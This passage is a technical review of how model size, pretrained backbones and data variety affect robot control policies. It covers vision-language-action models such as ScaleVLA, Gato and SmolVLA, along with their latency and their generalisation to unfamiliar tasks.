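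A larger pretrained backbone can also partly make up for scarce robot data. Yu and colleagues found that a policy with a 552-billion-parameter backbone did slightly better after 10 demonstrations than one with a 2-billion-parameter backbone after 50.

The companies differ in both the amount of data and the starting point, so it isn't possible to tell how much each contributes to the contrast. Training a 1-billion-parameter model with a pretrained backbone on Generalist AI's data would help separate the two. If that model also stalled, the amount of data would be the more likely cause.

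### More hours or more variety

Hours are a crude measure of data, because a model may learn more from an hour of a new task than from another hour of a familiar one. Generalist AI says that quality and diversity mattered more than volume in its experiments. In its published comparison of eight pretraining datasets, prediction errors differ by less than 5%. The published results don't show the effect of volume.

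The best dataset depends on the measure. Combining two kinds of recordings from one supplier led to higher prediction error than using either kind alone. But it also led to lower reverse KL divergence, which is high when a model produces actions that the demonstrators would be unlikely to take. The combined data may have taught the model several valid ways to do a task. Such a model can have high prediction error just because it does the task differently from the demonstrator.

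Variety in the training data can also make a network worse at the tasks it trained on. In *A System for Morphology-Task Generalization via Unified Representation and Behavior Distillation*, Furuta, Iwasawa and colleagues (2022) trained single networks to control simulated ants, centipedes, claws and worms with different numbers of limbs or segments. Each environment paired one body with one task, such as reaching a point or touching a ball. For each environment, they trained a separate expert by reinforcement learning and recorded about 12,000 steps of its behaviour for the network to imitate. The score was the remaining distance to the goal, scaled so that 1 is the typical starting distance and 0 is the distance at which the task counted as done.

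On these in-distribution tests, more data per environment and more parameters both improved the score. A transformer with 0.4 million parameters matched a simple network with 3.1 million. Performance fell as the number of environments per model rose from 12 to 25 to 50, but less for the transformers than for the simple network.

If each environment kept its own 12,000 steps, the total data grew with the number of environments, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the cause. Interference between tasks is a more likely explanation. However, Furuta and colleagues tested each network on the environments it had trained on, so the larger sets may simply have contained harder ones. The worms, for example, ended up nearly three times as far from their goals as the average body.

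RoboCat, by contrast, benefited from training on more tasks. It was far larger than these networks, and its tasks had more in common. Either difference could explain why variety helped.

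## Does a larger pretrained backbone make a better robot controller, and can it run fast enough?

A larger backbone has improved robot control in some experiments, most clearly when there were few demonstrations to learn from. But in comparisons that use the same training recipe and models of up to about 30 billion parameters, size predicts success poorly. The strongest results come from a 552-billion-parameter backbone, which differs from the smaller models in more than size. The need to run fast limits model size much less than it did for Gato, because the large network no longer has to run for every movement.

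### How a backbone drives an arm

The backbone of a VLA can usually describe pictures and answer questions about them. It can recognise a charger and a socket, but it has no output for moving a gripper. Designers add one in several ways, which Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-0.7*, sort into three families:

- The backbone writes out each action as a string of tokens, as it would write a sentence. Google's RT-2 and OpenVLA work this way, which becomes slow when a robot needs frequent commands or has many joints.
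- The backbone only encodes the images and the instruction, and a separate action network turns the finished encoding into movements.
- The action network runs alongside the backbone and draws on its layers one by one, as in π0 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

Backbones shrank for several years. RT-2's had 55 billion parameters in 2023, according to *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026), while OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters in total. A recent version of Nvidia's robot model GR00T uses a 2-billion-parameter backbone. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) links the preference for small backbones to the need to run in real time on hardware near the robot. ScaleVLA, from November 2026, made the backbone larger instead.

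ScaleVLA uses a separate action network, trained by a method called flow matching. Suppose the demonstrator's command at some moment was 0.5, and the program draws a random starting value of −0.3. The straight path from −0.3 to 0.5 has a velocity of 0.8. In training, the network receives a point on that path, such as 0.1 at the halfway mark, along with the backbone's features and the robot's joint positions, and learns to output 0.8. When the robot is running, the program starts from a random value, such as −0.3, and adds a quarter of the network's predicted velocity at each step, moving through −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.5. Different starting values can lead to different commands, so the network can output a command to pass an obstacle on the left or one to pass it on the right, instead of an average of the two.

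### Six backbones and one action network

Yu and colleagues compared two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, three of Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 and one of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Within each benchmark, every policy had the same action network with the same random starting weights, and trained on the same demonstrations and budget. The backbones stayed frozen, so training changed only the action network and the adapter that feeds it. Freezing also saved a lot of computation, because they could run each recorded image through the backbone once and store the result.

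With the smaller backbones, the policies use the output of a layer a little over halfway up, such as layer 37 of 64 in the 32-billion-parameter ones. The parameter counts below are for the full original models, but the later layers don't run, so the networks in use are smaller.

| Backbone | LIBERO, familiar tasks | LIBERO-PRO, changed objects or surroundings | RoboCasa, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
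| Qwen 2B | 91.2% | 29.3% | 45.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 93.6% | 22.8% | 43.3% |
| Cosmos 2B | 90.7% | 23.3% | 42.8% |
| Cosmos 8B | 93.7% | 31.3% | 45.6% |
| Cosmos 32B | 94.0% | 30.1% | not reported |
| DeepSeek 552B | 96.1% | 45.1% | 54.9% |

On the familiar LIBERO tasks, success rose with model size in both the Qwen and Cosmos families, and the 552-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did best. The ratio of successes to failures was 9.8 for Cosmos 2B, 15.7 for Cosmos 32B and 24.6 for DeepSeek, so it grew about 1.6-fold with each roughly 16-fold increase in size. Only three points support this apparent regularity, and the last comes from a different model family.

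Nearly all of the difference came from LIBERO-Goal, where the policy has to tell instructions apart, and LIBERO-Long, where it has to chain several steps. On LIBERO's other two task groups, every policy succeeded in more than 97% of trials, so a better backbone had little room to improve the results.

Yu and colleagues trained each policy with one random seed, so part of any gap between policies may be luck. A separate experiment varied the amount of data, and its largest setting nearly repeats the main experiment because LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations per task. On LIBERO-Long, the 552-billion-parameter policy scored 90.2% in the main experiment and 86.8% in the near-repeat. Cosmos 8B scored 87.2%. The ranking on these longer tasks is therefore uncertain when demonstrations are plentiful.

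### Learning from five demonstrations

The advantage was much larger when Yu and colleagues cut the number of demonstrations:

| Demonstrations per task | Cosmos 2B | Cosmos 8B | Cosmos 32B | DeepSeek 552B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal, 5 | 39.4% | 60.6% | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 10 | 55.0% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| LIBERO-Goal, 50 | 85.6% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| LIBERO-Long, 5 | 24.0% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 62.2% |
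| LIBERO-Long, 50 | 82.4% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 86.8% |

On LIBERO-Goal, increasing model size from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters added 38 points with five demonstrations per task, but only 10 points with fifty. With fifty demonstrations, Cosmos 32B matched the 552-billion-parameter model.

All of these policies trained for 5,000 steps, which was too few for the small backbone. When Yu and colleagues kept training on the same five demonstrations of each LIBERO-Goal task, the 2-billion-parameter policy rose from 39.4% to 67.4% after 20,000 steps and 69.6% after 40,000. The 552-billion-parameter policy reached 77.8% after only 2,000 steps and stayed there. The gap shrank from 38 points at 5,000 steps to 10 at 20,000, so most of the original difference was in how quickly the policies learned. On LIBERO-Long the gap also shrank, but it was still 21 points at 20,000 steps. The large backbone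 seems to learn more from scarce data on the longer tasks, though its advantage is smaller than the 5,000-step comparison suggests.

Extra demonstrations don't always shrink a larger policy's advantage. In RoboCasa's kitchens, the 552-billion-parameter policy beat the best smaller one by 5 points with 30 demonstrations per task and by 9 points with 100. No policy came close to the maximum score, so better features and more demonstrations could both still help.

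### Plugging in a charger

Yu and colleagues also tested three policies on a real two-armed robot. The right arm picks up a phone charger and hands it to the left arm, which has to line up the plug with a power strip, push it in and let go. With the charger near its usual position, the 552-billion-parameter policy succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the 2-billion-parameter one in 4 of 10. When the researchers moved the charger or the power strip beyond most of the positions in the training data, the larger policy succeeded in 8 of 15 trials and the smaller one in 5 of 15.

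With so few trials, two equally good policies would still show a gap at least as wide as 9 against 4 about 6% of the time, and one at least as wide as 8 against 5 nearly half the time. The combined result, 17 of 25 against 9 of 25, is more convincing, but it comes from a single task with one training run per policy.

The third policy used the backbone of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, which has roughly 3 billion parameters and had already been trained on large amounts of robot data. The policy succeeded in 8 of 10 trials in the usual position and 7 of 15 elsewhere. With so few trials, its performance can't be distinguished from that of the 552-billion-parameter policy. For this job, earlier training on robot data may have made up for most of a nearly 200-fold difference in size.

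All the failures with the charger in its usual position happened while the robot was inserting the plug. The largest policy was also faster at that stage, with a median of 58 seconds in successful trials, compared with 81 for the π0.5 backbone and 86 for the 2-billion-parameter one. These differences did not show up in prediction error on held-out demonstrations, which was almost identical for the largest and smallest policies (0.0094 and 0.0095). As with the peg and the hole, the average probably hides differences in the few moments that need precision.

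### Success after the scene changes

The trend from the familiar tasks did not hold for the smaller backbones on LIBERO-PRO, where the tasks differ from those the policies were trained on. From 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, Qwen gained 2.4 points on the familiar tasks but lost 6.5 on the changed ones. Cosmos gained 8 points from 2 billion to 8 billion, then lost about one point at 32 billion.

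The larger Qwen's lower success rate came from tasks with changed surroundings. In both groups of these tasks, it succeeded about half as often as the smaller Qwen (11.6% against 24.2%, and 12.6% against 25.2%). It did better than the smaller one when the objects changed (44.2% against 38.4%). Each figure is based on 500 trials, so chance in the trials can't explain the halving, but another training run might give a different result.

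The 552-billion-parameter policy beat the best smaller one by 14 points on average, but its lead came entirely from LIBERO-Goal tasks. On LIBERO-Object tasks, which require picking up different objects, it scored 31.2% when the surroundings changed, compared with 32.4% for Cosmos 32B.

### What else changed at 552 billion

On changed scenes, the results show no steady trend from 2 to 32 billion parameters, so the evidence that size helps there depends on the jump from 32 billion to 552 billion. The 552-billion-parameter model also had a different developer and different pretraining, and better data or a better training method could have produced better features at any size.

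The DeepSeek backbone also received more detailed input. In RoboCasa, a typical observation was 568 tokens for DeepSeek and 212 for all the other backbones. A finer description of the image might help an action network line up a plug with a socket even if the backbone were small. Yu and colleagues did not test a small backbone with more tokens, or the large one with fewer.

The DeepSeek model is also a mixture of experts, so its computation per token is much closer to that of the 32-billion-parameter models than its total of 552 billion parameters suggests. The experts not used for a given token still add to the model's capacity, since different tokens can draw on different stored knowledge.

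Freezing could distort the comparison further, because only π0.5's backbone had learned to control a robot. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much freezing the vision encoder, which turns pixels into features, lowers a policy's performance on Calvin, a test in which a simulated arm attempts chains of five tasks in a scene that was not in the training data. With everything trainable, Qwen2.5-VL completed 3.86 tasks per chain at 3 billion parameters and 4.06 at 7 billion. With the vision encoder frozen, the two sizes completed 2.86 and 2.82. Freezing removed the larger model's small advantage and left it well below the fully trained 3-billion-parameter model.

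The frozen features seem to lack information needed for control. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 4B to predict robot actions from real images, then froze the vision encoder and trained the policy. Success on a simulated benchmark rose from 27.6% to 45.7%. When they also kept the encoder frozen during the first stage, success hardly rose.

Freezing the backbone probably hurt the ScaleVLA policies less than it hurt those of Zhang and colleagues, who added new parameters amounting to less than 1% of each backbone. ScaleVLA's action network has 32 layers plus an adapter, so it can do a lot of the adapting itself. Yu and colleagues still measured how useful each backbone's features are without fine-tuning. Smaller backbones take much less compute to fine-tune, and the π0.5 result suggests that fine-tuning could close part of the gap between them and larger ones.

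### One recipe for many backbones

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment avoids the problem of freezing. They attached the same tiny action network to nine backbones and fine-tuned every parameter. Five of the results show how little size predicted:

| Backbone | Parameters trained | Calvin, tasks completed out of 5 | SimplerEnv | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
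| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 4.4 billion | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Within the Qwen3-VL family, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, did best on Calvin and LIBERO-Long. On SimplerEnv, a simulator for policies that learned from recordings of real robots, success rose up to 8 billion parameters and then fell, but each policy had only 96 trials, so the changes could be mostly chance. The smallest model's lead on LIBERO-Long is less likely to be chance, since it is at least 9 points over 500 trials. The largest model in the family is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, which may be why it performed like a small model.

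General ability did not reliably predict control performance either. Zhang and colleagues found that backbones that were better at answering questions about images also did better on Calvin, but not on the other two benchmarks. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on skills that sound useful for a robot, such as pointing at a location or judging distances. The models improved at those skills, but the policies built on them got slightly worse. Pretraining itself clearly mattered, because policies trained from scratch performed far worse on Calvin and SimplerEnv.

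Two other controlled studies found only small gains beyond a few billion parameters. *StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL policies on several benchmarks at once. Going from 2 billion to 4 billion parameters improved results by 18.1% on one part of SimplerEnv and 6.6% on a set of humanoid household tasks, but going to 8 billion added less than 1%. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also improved most between its two smallest sizes, then improved slightly at the third.

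*What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) varied one part of the policy at a time and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as camera angle, lighting and the wording of instructions. Enlarging the language backbone from 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters raised success by less than 2 percentage points. Success was 79.8% at 3 billion and 77.8% at 7 billion, a difference within the noise. Enlarging the action network from one layer to four added 9.4 points. Starting the action network with weights copied from the backbone's last layers, instead of random ones, added 7.1 points without slowing the policy.

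These studies conflict with ScaleVLA less than they seem to. From 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, ScaleVLA also found no consistent gain in new kitchens or changed scenes, and a gain of only about 3 points on familiar tasks with full data. None of the controlled studies went beyond 31 billion, so they can't rule out an improvement above that. They also trained on fairly large datasets, while ScaleVLA's clearest gains within one model family came with five or ten demonstrations. A larger backbone may well help most when robot data is scarce, which none of these three studies tested directly.

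### Small policies that keep up

Some very small VLAs compete with much larger ones. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) built one on a half-billion-parameter backbone and discarded the upper half of its layers. They limited each camera image to 64 tokens and pretrained on about 23,000 episodes shared online by hobbyists and researchers. SmolVLA performed about as well as VLAs ten times its size. The larger models had different designs and training data, so the result shows that good design can compensate for size but gives little evidence of how a larger SmolVLA would perform.

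*Cross-Platform Scaling of Vision-Language-Action Models from Edge to Cloud GPUs* (2025) comes closer to a fair test. Its QwenVLA model keeps the vision encoders and action network of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, but replaces the 7-billion-parameter language model with one of 1.5 billion. QwenVLA remained competitive on the LIBERO benchmark, but most good policies now score above 95% on it, so the result reveals little about what the smaller model lost.

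*VLA Foundry* (2026) reports the opposite result. A 2.1-billion-parameter policy with a pretrained Qwen3-VL backbone beat a 1.7-billion-parameter policy whose backbone the project had trained from scratch. *VLA Foundry* attributes this to a "stronger and larger" backbone. The winning policy was only about a quarter larger, which is unlikely to explain much of the improvement, so the quality of the pretraining is the more plausible cause.

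### Knowing what a plug is and fitting it in a socket

If a larger backbone helps, success rates alone can't show why. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, distinguish understanding the task from choosing movements that suit the physics. Two boxes may look identical, but a robot has to lift them differently if one is full of sand. Chen and colleagues argue that a model trained on still images and captions can't learn such properties at any size, because its data doesn't include the consequences of actions. They also point out that an object missing from the robot's demonstrations may be common in the backbone's pretraining data, so a test with "new" objects may measure what the backbone had already learned.

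Their argument about what a backbone can learn seems too strong. Text describes many physical consequences, including that sand is heavy, and a VLA also trains on robot recordings in which actions have effects. Their point about measurement is more convincing. In the charger trials, the policies took similar amounts of time to grasp the charger and pass it over, and differed mainly in how well they aligned the plug. The larger backbone is therefore unlikely to have helped by understanding the instruction better. It may have supplied more precise information about the plug's position, or features that helped the action network deal with contact. Varying the socket's friction without changing its appearance would help distinguish these two explanations.

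### From one pass per movement to one pass per chunk

Reed and colleagues limited Gato's size because the whole network had to run for every command, 20 times a second. They expected better hardware and network designs to allow larger models later.

Action chunks loosened the limit first, because the robot can carry out one chunk while the network computes the next. To keep the robot moving without pauses, the number of commands used from each chunk has to be at least

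commands per second × seconds of computation per chunk.

ScaleVLA's largest policy takes 216 milliseconds to compute each chunk of commands. At Gato's rate of 20 commands a second, a robot would execute about 4.3 commands in that time (20 × 0.216), so a chunk of five would be enough to keep it moving while the policy computes the next one. The policy already uses chunks of eight on LIBERO. Shukor and colleagues built SmolVLA to overlap computation and movement in this way, and the network can run on a separate computer.

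A separate action network reduces the cost of each chunk. Yu and colleagues timed both parts on Nvidia H200 data-centre chips:

| Backbone | Chips | Backbone time | Action network time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2B | 1 | 45 ms | 67 ms | 115 ms |
| Cosmos 8B | 1 | 52 ms | 69 ms | 125 ms |
| Cosmos 32B | 1 | 68 ms | 69 ms | 141 ms |
| DeepSeek 552B | 4 | 141 ms | 72 ms | 216 ms |

The medians in each row don't add up exactly, partly because sending the data takes about 3 milliseconds. If the 552-billion-parameter backbone ran at each of the four refinement steps instead of once, a chunk would take more than 600 milliseconds. ScaleVLA also avoids many more passes by generating no text, unlike general-purpose models that control robots by reasoning before each decision.

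Separating the action network does not have to reduce accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a policy whose backbone output actions as tokens was nearly five times as slow as policies that produced a whole chunk of actions at once, and its success rate was at least 15 points lower. Ye, Gao and colleagues also found that policies that output actions as tokens did worse on nearly all of their benchmarks.

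The 32-billion-parameter backbone took only 24 milliseconds longer than the 2-billion one because arithmetic accounts for little of the total time. Running 212 tokens through just over half the layers of a 2-billion-parameter model takes roughly half a trillion operations, at two operations per parameter for each token. An H200 could in principle finish these in under a millisecond, so most of the 45 milliseconds must go to other work, such as preparing the images and passing data between programs. Sixteen times the arithmetic would still take less than 10 milliseconds at the chip's full speed, although chips rarely reach full speed.

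Sparse activation extends this to the 552-billion-parameter model, which has 276 times as many parameters as Cosmos 2B but takes 1.9 times as long. Sparse activation reduces arithmetic but not memory, because any expert might be needed for the next token, so all of them have to stay loaded. This is one reason the model needs four data-centre chips, which a robot can't easily carry. In the charger trials, the delay between sending an observation and receiving a chunk was 384 milliseconds for the larger policy and 311 for the 2-billion-parameter policy. The larger policy still finished successful trials sooner, in a median of 114 seconds compared with 147, because it spent less time fumbling with the plug.

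### Reaction time

Chunks let a slow network supply enough commands, but they don't make the robot react sooner to changes. If a cup tips over just after the camera takes a picture, the robot finishes the commands planned up to the next picture and then waits for the network. With eight commands at 20 per second and 216 milliseconds of computation, the delay can reach 400 + 216 = 616 milliseconds, longer than the roughly 400 milliseconds a cup takes to fall from a table to the floor. Gato took a new picture every 50 milliseconds and had to respond within the next 50, so its delay was at most about 100 milliseconds.

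Using five commands from each chunk instead of eight would shorten the delay, but it could still reach 466 milliseconds, and with fewer than five the robot would have to pause between chunks. Yu and colleagues recommend reporting how old the observation is when the robot acts on it, because a high command rate can hide slow reactions.

A robot plugging in a charger can tolerate such delays because nothing moves unless the robot moves it, but a robot that is catching an object or driving may not be able to. The simulated cars in Waymo's scaling experiments replanned every 100 milliseconds, and even the 2-billion-parameter version of ScaleVLA is too slow for that on the hardware that Yu and colleagues used.

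Smaller policies can react much faster. Sun and colleagues' final design has about 3.75 billion parameters, roughly three times as many as Gato, and produces a chunk of commands in 39 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card. That is fast enough to take a new picture for every command at 20 commands a second, as Gato did. For tasks that need quick reactions, the practical limit on size has risen since 2022, but by far less than the jump from 1.2 billion to 552 billion parameters.

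## Do larger agents also do better outside their training distribution?

Larger agents have usually done better on unfamiliar tasks too, when their training data covered many different tasks. In a few cases, a larger agent did better on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones, or did worse after training on very little data. It is less certain how the gains on familiar and unfamiliar tasks compare, because few experiments measure both at several agent sizes.

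### Three claims about size and generalisation

Imagine a small agent that succeeds in 60% of trials on familiar tasks and 40% on unfamiliar ones. A larger agent reaches 80% on the familiar tasks. Its score on the unfamiliar ones depends on which of three claims is right:

| Claim | Larger agent on unfamiliar tasks | Gap between familiar and unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off: larger agents generalise worse | 30% | Grows from 20 to 50 points |
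| Lag: they generalise better, but gain less than on familiar tasks | 50% | Grows from 20 to 30 points |
| Joint gain: both scores improve together | 60% | Stays at 20 points |

The gap between performance inside and outside the training distribution grows if larger agents improve inside it but get worse outside it (a trade-off). It also grows if they improve in both settings, but more slowly outside (a lag). A growing gap alone therefore doesn't make the larger agent the worse choice. Under a lag, it is still the better agent to use in an unfamiliar kitchen.

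Whether a result counts as a lag or a joint gain also depends on how improvement is measured. In this example, the ratio of successes to failures on familiar tasks rose 2.7-fold, from 1.5 to 4. The same rise on unfamiliar tasks would raise the success rate from 40% to 64%, so reaching 60% is a joint gain in percentage points but a slight lag in ratios. The trade-off claim is easier to test, because an experiment needs to show only whether the score on unfamiliar tasks goes up or down.

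### What pretraining added on Gato's held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues held four tasks out of Gato's training data: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, an assembly task for a simulated arm, collecting apples in DM Lab (a set of 3D navigation tasks), and the Atari game Boxing. They fine-tuned the network on each task because its context window couldn't hold enough of a demonstration for it to learn from a prompt.

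The experiment compared four starting points to find out which earlier training data helped. One network had trained on all the remaining data, one only on tasks from the same domain as the new task, and one only on text and images. The fourth started from random weights.

| Held-out task | Best starting point | Effect of pretraining on text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | All data, followed by same-domain data | None |
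| Assembly | All data, by a smaller but consistent margin | Harmful |
| Apple collecting | All data and same-domain data, both close to the maximum reward | Helpful |
| Boxing | Random weights | No benefit |

The cart and the assembly task involve no images, which probably explains why training on captioned photographs did not help with either. The images in the apple task look fairly natural, so some of what the network learned from photographs could carry over. Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. That can't be true of Atari games in general, since Lee and colleagues fine-tuned agents on held-out Atari games and the larger agents did better than the smaller ones.

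These results show that transfer depends on how the new task relates to the earlier training data, and that unrelated data can hurt. They don't show how size affects transfer, because all four networks had 364 million parameters, a size chosen to save compute. A larger network might have done better on Boxing, or even worse.

### Stacking new shapes at three sizes

Reed and colleagues did compare the three sizes of Gato in a different fine-tuning experiment, with the block-stacking robot in simulation. The pretraining data contained no episodes with the five test sets of block shapes. They fine-tuned Gato on between one and 5,000 demonstrations with those shapes.

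After 10 episodes, the full-sized Gato matched the expert that had supplied the demonstrations, and after 100 or 1,000 it did better than the expert. The 79-million-parameter version did clearly worse than both larger versions. In general, larger networks needed fewer episodes.

The exception was the 364-million-parameter version, which got worse after fine-tuning on a single episode. One episode shows one arrangement of blocks for 20 seconds, so a network can fit it by memorising a path without learning to respond to where the blocks are. Reed and colleagues report no such drop for the 1.18-billion-parameter version, which suggests that more parameters do not always make this problem worse.

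The experiment is good evidence against a trade-off between performance on familiar and new shapes in this setting. It can't show whether performance on new shapes improves with network size as much as performance on familiar ones or lags behind, because there are no matching scores by size for familiar shapes. The largest network may have been better at stacking before it encountered the new shapes, and so had less left to learn.

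A harder test changed the goal of the task. Every stacking demonstration in the pretraining data showed the red block going on the blue one, and the new task was to put blue on green. People recorded 500 demonstrations of it on the real robot in 2 hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated demonstrations, Gato succeeded in 60% of trials. A network trained from scratch on the same data succeeded in 0.5%, so pretraining helped a great deal. *A Generalist Agent* reports this result only for the full-sized Gato, so a smaller version might have adapted just as well.

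### More training tasks, more use for parameters

DeepMind's AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), learned by trial and error in a simulated 3D world with a huge supply of automatically generated tasks. At test time it made several attempts at an unseen task with its weights fixed, so it could improve only by using its memory of earlier attempts. Larger networks did better on the unseen tasks, and the extra parameters helped more when the pool of training tasks was larger.

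Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of familiar and unfamiliar tasks, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks on recordings of teams in four simulated environments. The networks are close relatives of transformers that replace attention with retention, which takes less compute. In the hardest environment, robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and the episode ends if two robots collide. The test tasks had different numbers of robots or different warehouse layouts from the training tasks, and the networks got no fine-tuning.

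Hidaoui and colleagues tested networks with 116,000 to 13 million parameters in the warehouse environment. Scores on training and test tasks both rose consistently up to 6.2 million parameters. In the other three environments, which are easier, both scores also rose together but levelled off at smaller sizes. The pattern held for behaviour cloning and two offline reinforcement learning methods. This is the clearest evidence that larger agents improve on training and test tasks together, although the largest network has only a sixth as many parameters as the smallest Gato model.

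More data did not have the same effect as more parameters. When Hidaoui and colleagues added recordings of the same warehouse tasks, scores rose on those tasks but levelled off on the test tasks. Using only recordings from late in the data-collecting agent's training, when it performed well, also helped much more on the training tasks than on the test tasks.

Adding new tasks worked far better. On average, networks trained on many warehouse tasks scored about 5.4 times as high on the test tasks as networks trained on one. The trade-off was that, at a fixed network size, scores on the training tasks gradually fell as the number of tasks grew. Hidaoui and colleagues think the network was running out of capacity, in which case a larger network would fix the problem.

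### A limit on what size can do

Hidaoui and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly an agent can do on a new task. An agent's regret is the reward it misses compared with the best possible policy for that task. If its regret on every training task is at most ε, then

regret on a new task ≤ ε + 2 × L × d

Here d is the distance from the new task to the most similar training task, measured by how much their rewards and their responses to actions differ. L is the most that any policy's total reward can change per unit of distance. The bound includes a factor of 2 because moving to the new task can both lower the agent's reward and raise the best policy's reward.

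If ε = 0.2, L = 1 and d = 0.15, the limit on the new task is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A larger network that halves ε lowers this limit to 0.4. The limit on familiar tasks also falls by 0.1, which looks like joint gain. But that is a drop of half on the familiar tasks and only a fifth on the new task, which looks like lag. Adding a training task that halves d would lower the original limit of 0.5 to 0.35. With the original training tasks, the limit can't fall below 0.3, however large the network is.

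This helps explain why variety matters so much, but it doesn't rule out a trade-off, because the formula gives only an upper limit on an agent's regret. If a small network's regret were far below its limit of 0.5 and a larger network's were right at its limit of 0.4, the larger one would do worse on the new task.

The proof also assumes that similar tasks reward similar behaviour. Hidaoui and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail when a small change alters the whole structure of a task. For example, adding one shelf across the only aisle of a warehouse barely changes the map but can make every known route useless.

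### Predicting the body instead of the expert

How well a network transfers also depends on what it predicts. In *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control*, Schubert, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks with Gato's architecture to predict whole sequences of observations, actions and rewards. Such a network can control a robot either as a cloned policy, which predicts the expert's next action, or as a dynamics model, which predicts what will happen after a proposed action.

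A dynamics model needs a planner to choose actions. Schubert and colleagues used a very simple planner that generates random sequences of actions and uses the network to predict the result of each. If three sequences have predicted total rewards of 4, 7 and 5.5, the agent takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total, 7, observes what happens, and plans again.

The experiments tested both methods on simulated bodies made of chains of limbs, with 4 to 20 movable joints. The goal was always to move forward at one metre per second. The training data came from experts controlling 1,000 or 10,000 bodies, and the test used ten new bodies without fine-tuning.

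The larger network, with 362 million parameters, earned about half of the maximum reward on the new bodies when used as a dynamics model, and did better than the smaller one. The cloned policy used the same weights but showed no significant generalisation, even though its prompt contained a recording of optimal behaviour on the new body. The dynamics model started without such a recording.

A cloned policy trained on a single body reached about 80% of the best score on that body, so poor data or too little capacity can't explain the failure. More likely, similar bodies can need very different movements; some do best by walking like a centipede and others by rolling. A slightly longer limb may completely change the best action but only slightly change the result of any given action. Schubert and colleagues also suggest that random proposals make the agent less likely to get stuck repeating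 a wrong prediction.

The comparison favours the dynamics model in one respect, because the planner runs the network on many imagined futures before each movement, while the cloned policy only predicts the next action. A 77-million-parameter version predicted about 500 tokens a second on one core of a Google AI chip, so planning was slow, and in extreme cases a single step could take tens of seconds.

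The results still make it hard to generalize about size. On unfamiliar bodies, a larger network was useful for predicting physics, but this did not make it good at imitation. Testing only cloned policies would have missed most of what the network had learned.

Even the dynamics model needed to be trained on bodies that resembled the new ones. In another experiment, Schubert and colleagues pretrained a network on 80 environments unlike the cart and pole. The network could not control the cart without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning it took 100 to 1,000 times less data than training a network from scratch. It took even less when the pretraining data also included carts with two or three poles.

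### What Figure's scaling law measures

In September 2026 the humanoid robot company Figure announced a scaling law for transferring human behaviour to robots and reported tests of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, called working in unseen places the "holy grail" of robotics. The scaling law and the home test results come from separate experiments, and neither experiment varies model size.

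In the homes, Figure compared two policies with the same architecture, training settings and task data. One started from random weights. The other had first trained on Index, Figure's dataset of people going about everyday activities. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's announcement, reproduces the counts from its chart:

| Task | Successes without Index | Successes with Index |
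|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure gave no credit for partly finished tasks and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. It calls the test "zero-shot", but the term applies only to the homes and objects. PyTorchKR explains that Figure fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each chore on data from other places, then used that version unchanged in every home. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the test objects did not appear in the task data.

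For the scaling law, Figure trained models on four amounts of Index data, each twice the one before. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, says the company kept the model size, task data and evaluation the same. The error in predicting the robot's next action fell with every doubling. Figure used the results from the three smaller datasets to forecast the error for the largest, and the forecast was off by 0.54% of the total drop in error from the smallest dataset to the largest. If the error had fallen from 100 to 80 units, the forecast would have been off by about 0.1 units.

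The forecast is accurate, but it rests on only four points over an eightfold range and covers only one doubling. The law also describes prediction error rather than task success. The published success rates only compare using no Index data with Index pretraining, so they can't show how success grows with the amount of data. Varying the data fits Figure's general view (*Introducing Index* has a section headed "Generalization is a Data Problem"), but it doesn't show whether a larger Helix would do better in unseen homes.

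Figure calls its law the first of its kind measured on a humanoid robot. The words "on a humanoid robot" matter because *EgoScale* (2026) had reported a similar law in February for robots with dexterous hands. Its validation loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the hours of first-person human video used, up to 20,854 hours. The loss also correlated strongly with performance on real robots, a link that Figure's four-point curve doesn't test.

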